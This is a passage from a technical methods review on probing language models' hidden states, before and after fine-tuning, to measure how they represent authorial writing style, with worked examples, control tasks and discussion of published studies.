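α and the layer should also be chosen using only the training groups. Tsatsos chose the layer separately within each fold (each split into training and test groups). Picking the best of 32 layers on the test passages would inflate the score even if the layers differed only by luck. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random passage by A above a random passage by B, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

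If each model is probed on passages it wrote itself, differences in the text can look like differences between the models. For example, if the tuned model writes more semicolons than the base model, their hidden states will differ because the text differs. A single frozen model reading both sets of passages would show the difference too, and so would a count of semicolons. Running both sets through both models is a good check. If the base model's states separate the two sets as well as the tuned model's states do, the probe has found a difference between the texts but no evidence of a change in how the model represents them.

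### Three designs for a before-and-after comparison

The simplest design trains a fresh probe on each model's states and compares the two scores. A higher score for the tuned model means that fine-tuning made the authors easier to separate with a linear boundary. Equal scores mean that the authors are equally easy to separate this way in both models, but the models may still arrange their states differently and behave very differently. Kulumba and colleagues examined encoders, models that read text without generating it, which they had fine-tuned to match papers by the same academic authors. An encoder that compared passages token by token found 48.5% of the right matches in its top 20 results, against 12.1% for one that compared averages. But fresh probes for features such as punctuation density and word length did about equally well on both encoders and on a third that had not been tuned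 for authorship.

A second option is to train the probe on the base model's states and apply it unchanged to the tuned model's. If the probe scores well, the direction that separated the authors before fine-tuning still separates them. If it scores badly, the distinction may have disappeared or may now lie along a different direction, and telling which requires training a new probe on the tuned model's states.

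| Fresh probe on base | Fresh probe on tuned | Base probe on tuned | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | The authors are still separated along much the same direction |
| Accurate | Accurate | Chance | The direction has turned, or all the states have shifted to one side of the boundary |
| Chance | Accurate | Chance | Fine-tuning made the distinction linearly decodable |
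| Accurate | Chance | Chance | Fine-tuning removed the distinction or made it nonlinear |

A score at chance is weaker evidence than a high one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists "not encoded" among the conclusions that a low score can't support, since the probe may be too weak. A high score is also limited evidence, because the model may never use what the probe can decode.

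In the remaining design, the labels are the models instead of the authors. The probe receives a hidden state and predicts whether it came from the base model or the tuned one. Both versions of a passage have to stay in the same fold. Accurate prediction shows only that fine-tuning moved the states in some consistent way. An adapter that added a nearly constant vector to every state would produce a perfect score, whatever it had learned. The design is more useful for comparing two adapters trained on different authors, provided the researcher also compares two trained on the same author from different random seeds. If the probe separates the same-author pair just as well, it is detecting differences between training runs.

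### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a base model has two-dimensional hidden states, which cluster around (1, 0) for passages by author A and around (−1, 0) for passages by author B. A probe trained on these states will have w pointing along (1, 0) and b = 0, so it assigns a passage to A whenever the first coordinate is positive.

Now suppose fine-tuning rotates every state by 90°. The means move to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first coordinate now contains only random scatter, so the transferred probe is right half the time. A fresh probe, with w along (0, 1), does as well as the original did. Someone who ran only the transferred probe would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had erased the difference between the authors. Running only fresh probes would miss the rotation, because their accuracy stays the same.

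Suppose instead that fine-tuning adds (3, 0) to every state. The means are now (4, 0) and (2, 0), and the transferred probe assigns every passage to author A. With equal numbers of passages from each author, its accuracy is 50%. But A's passages still score higher than B's, so the AUC is unchanged, and a researcher who reports both measures will notice the discrepancy. The probe can be repaired by subtracting the average difference between the tuned and base states over the training passages, (3, 0), from each tuned state. This returns the means to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and requires no author labels.

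Subtracting the tuned states' own mean is riskier. If 80% of the passages were by A, that mean would be (3.6, 0), which would leave A's states around (0.4, 0), close to the boundary.

A linear probe for model identity gives the opposite impression in both cases. After the shift, a boundary at 1.5 on the first coordinate separates base from tuned states perfectly, even though the authors' relative positions haven't changed. After the rotation, both models' states average (0, 0), so logistic regression fits w = 0 and performs at chance, even though the direction that separates the authors has rotated by 90 degrees.

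Smaller rotations cost a transferred probe surprisingly little. A rotation by an angle θ leaves a share cos θ of the distance between the means along w, which is 87% at 30°. If each author's scores follow a bell curve, with the two means d′ standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from d′ = 2, the AUC is 0.92. It falls to 0.89 after a rotation of 30° and to 0.76 after 60°.

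### What happens to transferred probes in practice

Tsatsos found rotations of this size in real models, though for harmful requests rather than style. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 450 prompts, some unsafe and some safe but alarming ("How can I kill a Python process?"), then applied them to two successors of each base model, one fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning and one tuned by its developer for chat. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

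In the models fine-tuned on reasoning, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that fresh probes achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to w, so it couldn't affect the score.

Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harmfulness, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Fine-tuning on reasoning rotated them by comparable amounts, so the angles for harmfulness aren't evidence that training affected it in particular. A study of style needs the same comparison, because a 30° turn in the direction for Melville is unremarkable if the directions for arbitrary divisions of the passages turn just as far.

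A transferred probe can also keep working because the model has hardly changed. Tsatsos left out versions trained only by reinforcement learning after finding that their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's.

LoRA adapters can reduce a probe's performance more. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on invented documents to make models believe false things. They fitted a truth probe on the unmodified chat model Qwen3-14B and used it to separate statements about real entities from statements about fictional ones. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 with an adapter trained on the chat model, and to 0.75 with one trained on the pretrained model and then added to the chat model. A style adapter is the same kind of update, so a probe fitted before fine-tuning may not stay accurate afterwards. A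 frozen probe alone also can't show whether the adapter removed the distinction or changed how the model represents it.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The easiest control is to shuffle the author labels and train the probe again. Accuracy on held-out passages should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the original score came at least partly from a leak or from picking the best result among many, and it doesn't justify calling the author decodable.

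Shuffling labels passage by passage misses an important leak, which occurs when excerpts from the same book appear in both the training and the test data. The shuffled labels follow no pattern within a book, so the probe fails and the experiment looks sound. If the researcher instead gives each whole book a random label, the probe can learn which label each book received and will do well on the held-out excerpts, which shows that it is recognising books.

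Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a related mistake, which is to credit the model with something that the probe learned by itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or another of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition. The assignments have no linguistic logic, so a probe can learn them only by identifying words and memorising the list. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

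selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one nonlinear hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was 0.1 points more accurate on real parts of speech, but it could have reached nearly the same score by memorising.

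Selectivity also helps when comparing layers or models. The linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. Fine-tuning an adapter could likewise make individual words easier to read from the hidden states. A probe for a word-related habit would then improve even if the model represented the habit no better than before.

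Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. In a study of style, they work for questions such as whether the author will put a comma after the current word. For the authorship of a passage, the closest equivalent is the test in which each book gets a random label.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks give each word one fixed label, which removes the ambiguity of real language and may make the task trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the probe is applied to a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. A difference in selectivity between two models can therefore come from task accuracy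 or control accuracy, and a comparison should report both.

### Simple or expressive probes

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a probe should be linear. Those who favour simple probes want to find information that is easy to extract, and worry that a powerful probe will learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's results support them, since linear probes and their close variants were the most selective they tested. Nonlinear probes could be made more selective with careful tuning. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 points, but dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes, didn't reliably help.

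The case for expressive probes is that a model may encode a property nonlinearly. In Hewitt and Liang's other task, predicting which word each word grammatically depends on, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9%, compared with 89.0% for the simpler probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues go further, arguing that a probe estimates how much information the states contain about a property, and that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate.

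That approach can miss a difference between two models because the text itself contains all the evidence about its author. If a layer preserves the text, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data could identify the author from it both before and after fine-tuning. The amount of information would be the same even if fine-tuning had made it far easier to use.

Ease of extraction is therefore the better thing to compare, and a linear probe measures it more directly than a nonlinear one. A small nonlinear probe is still a useful second test, because if the linear score falls after fine-tuning and the nonlinear score holds, the distinction probably survives in another form. Both models need the same type of probe and the same hyperparameter search, or a difference between the probes may look like a difference between the models.

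### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy although one needed far more examples to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that takes the effort into account. They imagine a sender who wants to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits the first t_1 labels without help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With n labels in S blocks, K possible labels, and θ_i for the probe trained on the first t_i examples, the total length in bits is

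L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θ_i}(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} | h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}).

Suppose 400 passages by two authors are split into blocks ending at passages 50, 100, 200 and 400. The first 50 labels take one bit each to encode. If the probe on the tuned model gives the correct author a probability of 0.7 in the second block, 0.9 in the third and 0.95 in the fourth, encoding all the labels takes 50 + 25.7 + 15.2 + 14.8, or about 106 bits. If the probabilities on the base model are 0.55, 0.7 and 0.95, it takes about 159 bits. The author is therefore easier to learn from the tuned model's states, a difference that final accuracy would miss because both probes end up equally good.

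Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using description length. On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 173. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of ten probe settings, but the real labels had a shorter description length in all ten. Description length also ranked ELMo's layers consistently, whereas changing the probe's random seed could reverse the ranking by accuracy. The block sizes and the order of the passages affect the result, so they should be identical for both models.

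### Baselines that use only the text

A probe may identify an author from the vocabulary in the text, without depending on anything the model has computed. The control is a classifier trained on the same folds, using counts of words or short character sequences (n-grams). In Tsatsos's main test set, where alarming words occurred in both safe and unsafe prompts, the best such classifier reached an AUC of 0.728 and the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from other sources, the classifier scored 0.640 and the weakest probe only 0.669. Laubrock found that word n-grams, like the probes, separated human from AI-written texts well. Such a result gives no reason to think the model represents authorship as more than a collection of surface features.

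A second baseline applies the probe to the vectors the model looks up for each token, before the first layer. Like the n-gram baseline, it shows how much of the probe's score the words alone can account for, so that this part isn't credited to the layers. If an adapter changes only the attention matrices, these input vectors are identical in the base and tuned models. The n-gram baseline is identical too, because both models are given the same passages. Neither baseline can therefore explain a difference between the two models' scores.

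A randomly initialised model is a useful third baseline, because even random layers mix information from neighbouring words. In Voita and Titov's experiments with a larger set of texts, a part-of-speech probe reached 95.7% accuracy on a version of ELMo with random weights above the input layer, compared with 97.8% on the trained version.

### Enough passages and enough training runs

Small test sets can make chance differences look like effects of fine-tuning. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimated that telling two probes apart takes about 40,000 training examples for states of 4,096 numbers and a margin of five percentage points. Their calculation seems to undercount the possible probes. It uses 2³² × 4,097, but 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each give (2³²)^4097. With that number, the guaranteed margin is larger than 100 points and so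 rules nothing out. The sample sizes they recommended worked well in their experiments, but the formula doesn't explain why.

Their significance test is more useful. McNemar's test ignores the passages that both probes get right or both get wrong, and compares the rest:

χ² = (n₀₁ − n₁₀)²/(n₀₁ + n₁₀).

Suppose that, of 400 test passages, only the tuned model's probe classifies 30 correctly, and only the base model's probe classifies another 18 correctly. The tuned model's probe is three percentage points more accurate, but χ² is (30 − 18)²/(30 + 18) = 3.0, below the usual threshold of 3.84. With four times as many passages in the same proportions, χ² would be 12, above the threshold.

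Even this test understates the uncertainty if many passages come from the same book, since they aren't independent. For example, 400 excerpts from three novels are closer to a sample of three than of 400. The remedy is to resample whole books when estimating the uncertainty, much as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* resamples whole questions.

Two adapters trained on the same text from different random seeds will differ, and using more passages doesn't remove that variation. With only one adapter, a researcher could mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the author's writing. Nutter and colleagues trained one of their false-belief adapters with three seeds. In one prompt format, the frozen truth probe had an AUC of 0.835, 0.842 and 0.827 on the resulting models. Single runs at LoRA ranks 128 and 256 gave 0.823 and 0.813, but that gap is smaller than the spread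 between seeds, so it isn't evidence that a higher rank does more damage. The adapters trained on the pretrained model and then transferred gave 0.924, 0.926 and 0.925, an advantage much too large to be due to the choice of seed.

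## What the model already represented before fine-tuning

A before-and-after comparison depends on the base model's score, which may already be high for well-known authors. Language models train on many novels, and a model can predict the next word of a novel more easily if it has learned how the author writes. Fine-tuning on an author's books might create a representation of the style, or it might make the model use one it already has. Experiments on models that haven't been fine-tuned help distinguish these two possibilities.

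### Eliot and Woolf in an untuned model

Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, cut George Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* into short excerpts and ran them through the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They took the hidden state at each excerpt's last token, compressed it to 64 dimensions, and trained a linear classifier on 70% of the excerpts to predict which novel each came from. Accuracy on the rest rose with excerpt length, up to 128 tokens, and with layer depth, passing 90% for long excerpts in deep layers. Three other models with one to two billion weights showed the same pattern.

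The rise with depth comes partly from probing only the last token. Before the first layer, the vector there represents that token alone, which might be a comma or half a word. Each attention block then adds information from earlier positions, so the rise doesn't show that the model computes style only in its upper layers. A probe that averages over all tokens has access to every word of the excerpt even before the first layer.

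With one novel per author, the classifier could also succeed by recognising the book, for example from its characters' names. Sarfati and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on 13 novels by seven authors, and it named the right novel for 75% of 128-token excerpts. It tended to confuse novels by the same author. The confusion rate between such novels was 46% for Hawthorne, 45% for Woolf and 38% for Austen, compared with 2% to 3% between these authors' novels and those by other authors. The researchers take this as evidence of style, since the novels have different subjects.

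The results for the other two authors weaken that argument. The rate was only 13% for Twain and 7% for Melville. Melville's *Moby-Dick* and *Pierre* appeared a year apart, but one is about a whaling voyage and the other about a family tragedy on land. Both Woolf novels are about young Englishwomen and marriage, so similar subjects could explain much of the confusion.

In two further tests, the probes may also have relied on subject matter. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each excerpt, a probe still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy, so it needed only the choice of words, which includes names and topics. They also trained a probe to tell Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French. It scored 79% in French and 82% on the English translations. The translators had replaced nearly every word, so the probe must have used something that survives translation.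 It might have used each author's way of narrating, but it could also have used the subject matter, since one novel is about a provincial marriage and the other is about a civil war.

The best control used fiction that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each wrote in a nineteenth-century manner on the same six themes. A linear probe on Llama's hidden states could still distinguish the two models' writing. Each model invented its own characters, so names may have helped the probe, but the broad theme can't explain the result.

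### Telling a user from GPT-3.5

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, studied ordinary users instead of novelists. Their method, StyleVector, needs a neutral version of each text a user has written, so they gave GPT-3.5 the same inputs (for example, an article that needed a headline) and collected its responses. For each user, they then trained a probe on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-chat to separate the user's real texts from GPT-3.5's. The average AUC was above 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth.

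The StyleVector paper concludes from its probe's high scores that the network encodes user-specific style throughout its layers. But GPT-3.5 wrote every negative example, so a probe could score just as high by detecting GPT-3.5's habits, without using anything particular to the user. The high score in the earliest layers makes this more likely. If the probe reads the last token, as StyleVector's steering method does, its activations in those layers probably contain little information from the rest of the text, and the probe may be detecting how GPT-3.5 ends a text.

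A simple check would be to train the probe on one user's texts and test it on another's. If the probe separates the second user's texts from GPT-3.5's equally well, it has learned to detect machine text. Using texts by other users as the negative examples would avoid this problem.

StyleVector's steering vector has the same ambiguity. For a user u with n past texts, it is the average difference

s_u = (1/n) Σ [h(x_i, y_i) − h(x_i, ŷ_i)],

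where x_i is an input, y_i is what the user wrote, ŷ_i is what GPT-3.5 wrote, and h is the hidden state at the last token. Part of s_u will be the difference between human writing in general and GPT-3.5's, which is roughly the same for everyone. Subtracting the average vector over many users would remove most of that shared part and leave what is particular to one person.

During generation, StyleVector adds the vector αs_u to the hidden state of each new token at one layer. Layers from about 15 of 32 onward worked best. One user wrote headlines such as "The Anxiety of Hiring a Nanny: Tips for the Screening Process". For an article on internet safety, the steered model produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The same model with a LoRA adapter trained on that user's headlines produced "Use parental controls to limit access to inappropriate content". Evidently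 the frozen model could already write in this user's pattern, and the added vector made it do so.

The overall scores are less striking. In word overlap with the user's own text, steering scored 0.283 for tweets, against 0.251 for the unmodified model and 0.234 for per-user adapters of rank 8. For abstracts, all three scored about 0.205. Overlap also depends on matching the content, so it is a poor measure of style. The adapters often did worse than the unmodified model, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a well-trained adapter can do.

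### Directions tested on two human authors

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, also worked with frozen models but tested their directions better. To find a direction for one aspect of an author's style, they had a model rewrite a passage by that author with the aspect reversed, for instance by turning figurative language into literal language, and subtracted the rewrite's average hidden state from the original's. They then checked whether new passages by that author had a higher projection onto the direction than new passages by another author. Most aspects separated the authors best in the middle layers.

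Both passages in this test were written by people, so a direction that detected only machine text would do no better than chance. The test therefore gives more convincing evidence than StyleVector's probe does that an untuned model represents differences between individual writers, although those writers may also write about different subjects.

The same directions could make a frozen model write more like the target. On a development set of Reddit posts, Llama-3.2-3B steered with four aspects combined scored 0.485 on an embedding-based style measure, compared with 0.055 for a single StyleVector-type direction. The advantage was much smaller with Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.678 against 0.655 on the Reddit test set. The two sets of scores use different scales. Showing Llama the author's posts and asking it to imitate them gave higher style scores than steering, but largely because it copied them.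 Its output's overlap with the posts was 0.591, against 0.039 for the steered model.

### What changes when a model learns to name authors

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, tested models before and after fine-tuning, though they trained the models to name a sentence's author, not to imitate the author's style. The sentences were 20 to 50 words long and came from 81 novels by 27 authors. They left one novel by each author out of training.

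Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B named the right author for 33% of the test sentences. Flan-T5-XL, an older model that reads a text with one stack of layers and writes its answer with another, did so for only one sentence. After fine-tuning, both were right more than half the time. Hicke and Mimno infer that Llama drew partly on novels it had memorised, while Flan-T5 learned its representations of style during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages (a correlation of 0.65), which is consistent with memorisation.

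The second half is less certain, because a model that can't name an author may still represent what sets the author apart. Another of their experiments suggests that Flan-T5 did. They ran the training sentences through the untuned model and averaged each word's hidden states separately for each author. The more an author's usage differed from the norm in these averages, the better the tuned model later identified that author (a correlation of 0.57). The measure also counts words an author never uses, so it mixes vocabulary with usage. Even so, the untuned model probably already represented some of the differences that the tuned model relied on.

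Fine-tuning also made Llama worse at recognising some authors. Its accuracy on Dickens fell from 88% to 44%, although its accuracy on Marie Corelli, a once-popular Victorian novelist, rose from 1% to 62%. Hicke and Mimno suggest that tuning erased some of what the model had memorised about Dickens. The information may instead have survived, but the tuned model stopped using it in its answers. When the tuned models were wrong, they named a few authors, such as George Gissing, far more often than the rest. Probing the hidden states for Dickens before and after tuning could help decide between these explanations, but the compressed version of Llama that Hicke and Mimno used didn't expose the internal values they needed.

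The researchers could inspect attention inside the tuned Flan-T5-XL. For each author, they listed the 20 input tokens that received the most distinctive attention from the author's name. Punctuation made up 16% of these tokens, compared with 12% in the equivalent lists for a model trained to name genres. Pronouns were the most frequent function words in the author lists, and "her" and "she" were the strongest markers of female authors. Attention shows which tokens the model drew information from, but not whether that information changed the answer.

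The tuned Flan-T5-XL relied on word order to identify authors. When Hicke and Mimno shuffled the words of the test sentences, it did worse than a simple classifier based on word counts. Sarfati and colleagues' probe reached 97% accuracy on shuffled excerpts from Eliot and Woolf, but they appear to have trained it on shuffled text, whereas Flan-T5 had learned from sentences in their normal order. Both results can hold, because an author can be identifiable from words alone even if a particular model relies on their order.

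### One encoder, three scoring rules

The matched encoders that Kulumba and colleagues studied are the clearest case of models with similar probe results but very different abilities. All started from ModernBERT-base, a 149-million-parameter encoder, and learned from the same academic papers with the same loss. Each training example contained an anchor passage, a second passage by the same group of authors, and a third by other authors in the same field. Training raised the anchor's similarity score with the second passage and lowered its score with the third.

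The encoders differed in how they computed that score. One rule averages all the token vectors in each passage and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages. Another, called late interaction, finds the best match in the candidate passage p for every token in the anchor a, and adds up the similarities:

s(a, p) = Σ_i max_j cos(h_i^a, h_j^p).

The third rule does the same with averaged pairs of neighbouring tokens.

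Averaging can lose differences between individual token vectors. Suppose the anchor has two token vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One candidate has the same two vectors, and the other has (0.7, 0.7) twice. Both candidates' averages point in the same direction as the anchor's, so the averaging rule gives each a perfect score of 1. Late interaction gives the first candidate 2 and the second about 1.4.

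The researchers averaged the hidden states at each of 23 layers and trained linear regressions, the probes, to predict nine kinds of stylistic feature: word length, capitalisation, vocabulary variety, punctuation density, function-word frequency, sentence length, hedging, citation density and discourse connectives. They trained on 10,000 passages and tested on 2,000. The results for the three encoders looked almost identical. The table gives the best R² (the share of variation that a probe predicted) for word length. Recall@20 is the share of correct matches that an encoder places in its top 20 results.

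| Scoring rule | Recall@20 | Best R² for word length | Layer where patching restores the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.121 | 0.575 | 10 |
| Late interaction, single tokens | 0.485 | 0.580 | 16 |
| Late interaction, pairs of tokens | 0.497 | 0.579 | 15 |

The first row combines two closely related encoders. The recall figure is for the one that uses plain averaging. The team probed and patched the other, which also learned how to weight the layers before averaging.

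Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the features were present before fine-tuning and that training changed only how the encoders used them. Their evidence that the features were already present is E5, an encoder never trained on authorship, whose best R² for word length was 0.576. But E5 is a different model, and probing ModernBERT before fine-tuning would have been a more direct test.

These features are also easy to recover. The density of full stops, for example, is close to a linear function of the average input vector, so any encoder that preserves which tokens are in its input should score about the same. None of the probes was trained to predict the author, so they can't show whether the encoders' representations of authorship differed.

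### Why the scoring rule might matter

The team's explanation begins with the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust each token's vector. With averaging, the score depends on a token only through the mean h̄ of the m vectors in the passage, so

∂s/∂h_j = (1/m) ∂s/∂h̄.

Every token gets an equal share of the gradient, so in a passage of 130 tokens, a revealing semicolon and an uninformative noun each get 1/130 of it. Late interaction can adjust tokens individually because each token's gradient depends on what it matched. The paper says that most tokens then receive no update at all. Under its scoring formula, this can be true only of tokens in the candidate passage, because every token in the anchor has a best match and therefore gets a gradient.

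From this the researchers predict that an encoder that averages will gather its evidence about authorship by the middle layers, while one that uses late interaction can keep refining separate tokens until near the end. The averaging encoder does have to gather the evidence into a form that survives averaging, but the formula doesn't require it to do so before the last layer.

They tested the prediction by activation patching on 148 sets of three passages (an anchor, a right passage and a wrong passage), each about 130 tokens long. In 50 sets, the wrong passage came from entirely different authors in the same field. In another 50, it shared at least one author with the anchor, and in the remaining 48, the right passage came from a different field. They ran the wrong passage through the encoder, replaced its hidden states at one layer with those of the right passage, let the later layers run,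 and checked how often the encoder then ranked the right authors first. They used only the sets that the encoder had ranked correctly before patching, which left 28 to 49 of each kind.

The averaging encoder passed 75% recovery at layer 10, and the late-interaction encoders did so at layers 15 and 16. During training, the layer where the averaging encoder's recovery began to rise moved earlier, from layer 15 after 3,000 steps to layer 13 after 10,000 and layer 9 by the end. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the encoder computed its scores, although the feature probes on the finished encoders closely matched those on E5.

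The layer numbers call for caution because the paper doesn't say which positions had their states replaced. The team presumably replaced only some, since replacing all of them would have given the later layers exactly what they receive from the right passage, and late interaction would have recovered fully at any layer. The paper also describes the signal as causally necessary at these layers, but restoring states shows only that they are sufficient to bring back the ranking. Showing that they are necessary would require removing them.

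Kulumba and colleagues trained these encoders to attribute text, and the encoders can't generate it. A text generator has no scoring rule of this kind, so there is no reason to expect its style to appear at layer 10 or 16. One finding does carry over to generators: two models can give the same results on a set of probes and still differ fourfold in performance.

### Recognising an author and writing like one

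A model can distinguish authors' styles without being able to write in them, and vice versa. An untuned model that distinguishes Eliot from Woolf is responding to text by one of them in its input, whereas a tuned model has to write in the author's style when the prompt contains none of the author's text. In a pilot test by Laubrock, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote German chat messages and then identified at most 7% and 14% of their own messages, respectively, as AI-written. Conversely, the models that Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested usually failed to imitate bloggers even with the bloggers' posts in the prompt, though nobody has checked whether those models' hidden states distinguished the bloggers.

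A simplified picture shows how fine-tuning could improve the writing without adding any knowledge of the style. Suppose a model's prediction is a mixture over possible authors a:

p(next token | text) = Σ_a p(a | text) · p(next token | a, text).

Suppose a semicolon has a 30% probability at some point in a text if the writer is Melville and 5% otherwise. After a neutral prompt, the base model gives Melville a 1% chance of being the writer, so the probability of a semicolon is about 5%. If fine-tuning raises Melville's chance to 90%, the probability of a semicolon rises to 27.5%, even though the model's representation of Melville's style hasn't changed. Putting several pages of Melville in the base model's prompt would have a similar effect. Real networks don't necessarily store a list of authors, but the StyleTunedLM results are consistent with part of this explanation, because the untuned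 model already imitated the target authors fairly well when its prompt included five excerpts.

If tuning works partly in this way, probing both models on Melville's own pages is a poor way to detect it, because the text already gives both models his style to continue. A neutral prompt is more revealing because, until the models start generating, both have processed the same text and none of it is Melville's. A probe trained to recognise Melville could then show whether the tuned model's hidden states had moved toward his side of the boundary. This would require that the probe still works on the tuned model and that an adapter trained on a different author doesn't cause the same shift.

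### The ceiling problem

A probe that is almost always right on the base model has little room to improve after fine-tuning. If two authors' probe scores follow bell curves 3.3 standard deviations apart, the AUC is 0.990. If fine-tuning widens the gap to 5 standard deviations, the AUC becomes 0.9998. The gap has grown by half, but the AUC has risen by less than 0.01, which might be too small to distinguish from noise with a few hundred test passages.

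If a probe already scores near the maximum before fine-tuning, an unchanged score afterward can't show that the model learned nothing. In an example outside style, Laubrock found that probes for whether a statement was true scored at or near the maximum in every model, yet further training still changed the models' answers. Reporting the gap between the means, or the description length, leaves more room to detect a change than reporting AUC or accuracy, but using a harder task is usually better.

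The probe scores in the encoder study were flat for a different reason. An R² of 0.58 is far from the maximum, so the scores had room to differ between encoders but didn't. The probes predicted surface features that apparently had little to do with how good an encoder was, so harder probes for the same kind of feature would still miss the change.

### Targets that leave room for change

Telling an author from imitators is harder than telling famous authors apart. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), three language models rewrote 96 versions of one story, about a bus journey in Paris, in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. A classifier trained on short character sequences from the novelists' own texts identified the author of 96.6% of held-out real excerpts, but it picked the intended author for only 66.4% of the imitations, where guessing would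 give 33%.

The study also ran all the texts through thirteen off-the-shelf embedding models. The real authors' texts formed clearly separate groups. The imitations, which all told the same story, overlapped heavily, though the imitations of Céline were the most distinct. Subject matter probably helped separate the originals, but some difference in style remained when the subject was the same.

A probe that distinguishes real Proust from machine-written Proust would have the same problem as StyleVector, because it could succeed by detecting that a machine wrote the text. Using human imitations avoids this. The book that supplied the bus stories includes pastiches of Balzac, Flaubert and Hugo, and Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers to imitate living authors. Another option is to have one model imitate several similar authors and test whether the probe can identify which author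 is being imitated.

Close collaborators are also hard to tell apart. When the wrong passage in Kulumba and colleagues' test shared an author with the anchor, the single-token encoder ranked it above the right one 36% of the time, compared with 2% when the two passages had no author in common. A researcher could also lower the starting score by shortening the excerpts until the base model's probe was right about 75% of the time, then using that length for both models.

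Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B could identify Dickens from most of his sentences but almost never identified Corelli from hers. Corelli is therefore a better choice than Dickens for studying what fine-tuning adds, and an unpublished author is better still.

Predicting single choices within a sentence comes closest to testing what a writer does. The researcher collects places where the author used a semicolon or a comma and gives both models the text up to that point. A probe on each model then uses the hidden state at the last word to predict which mark came next. The base model's probe will often be wrong, because both marks are usually possible. If the tuned model's probe does better on unpublished text, and the improvement is larger for this author than for similar ones, the tuned model's hidden states have gained information about which mark the author will choose.

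## Measuring the difference between the two models' activations

A probe can find only a property that someone has chosen and labelled in advance. A researcher who doesn't know what fine-tuning changed can instead subtract the base model's hidden states from the tuned model's. For text x, layer ℓ and token position t, the activation difference is

δ_ℓ,t(x) = h^tuned_ℓ,t(x) − h^base_ℓ,t(x).

### What an adapter adds and what reaches the residual stream

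It is easy to confuse the activation difference with the output of the adapter itself. At one weight matrix W, the adapter adds (α/r)BAz′, where z′ is the vector that the matrix receives in the tuned model. But z′ already differs from z, the vector that the same matrix receives in the base model, because the adapter has also changed the layers below. The outputs of the two matrices therefore differ by

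(W + (α/r)BA)z′ − Wz = (α/r)BAz′ + W(z′ − z).

At this matrix, the adapter contributes only the term with BA. The rest of the difference comes from the frozen weights acting on a changed input. The residual stream accumulates both kinds of change from every layer up to that point.

Suppose a model has three layers and its hidden state is a single number, starting at 4. Each frozen layer adds half of the incoming state, and the adapter adds 1 at every layer.

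| Layer | Adapter adds | Base state | Tuned state | Activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 13.5 | 18.25 | 4.75 |

The difference grows almost fivefold although the adapter does the same thing at each layer. It also grows as a share of the base state, from 17% to 35%, so dividing by the size of the state doesn't remove the growth. If each frozen layer subtracted half of the incoming state instead, the differences would be 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

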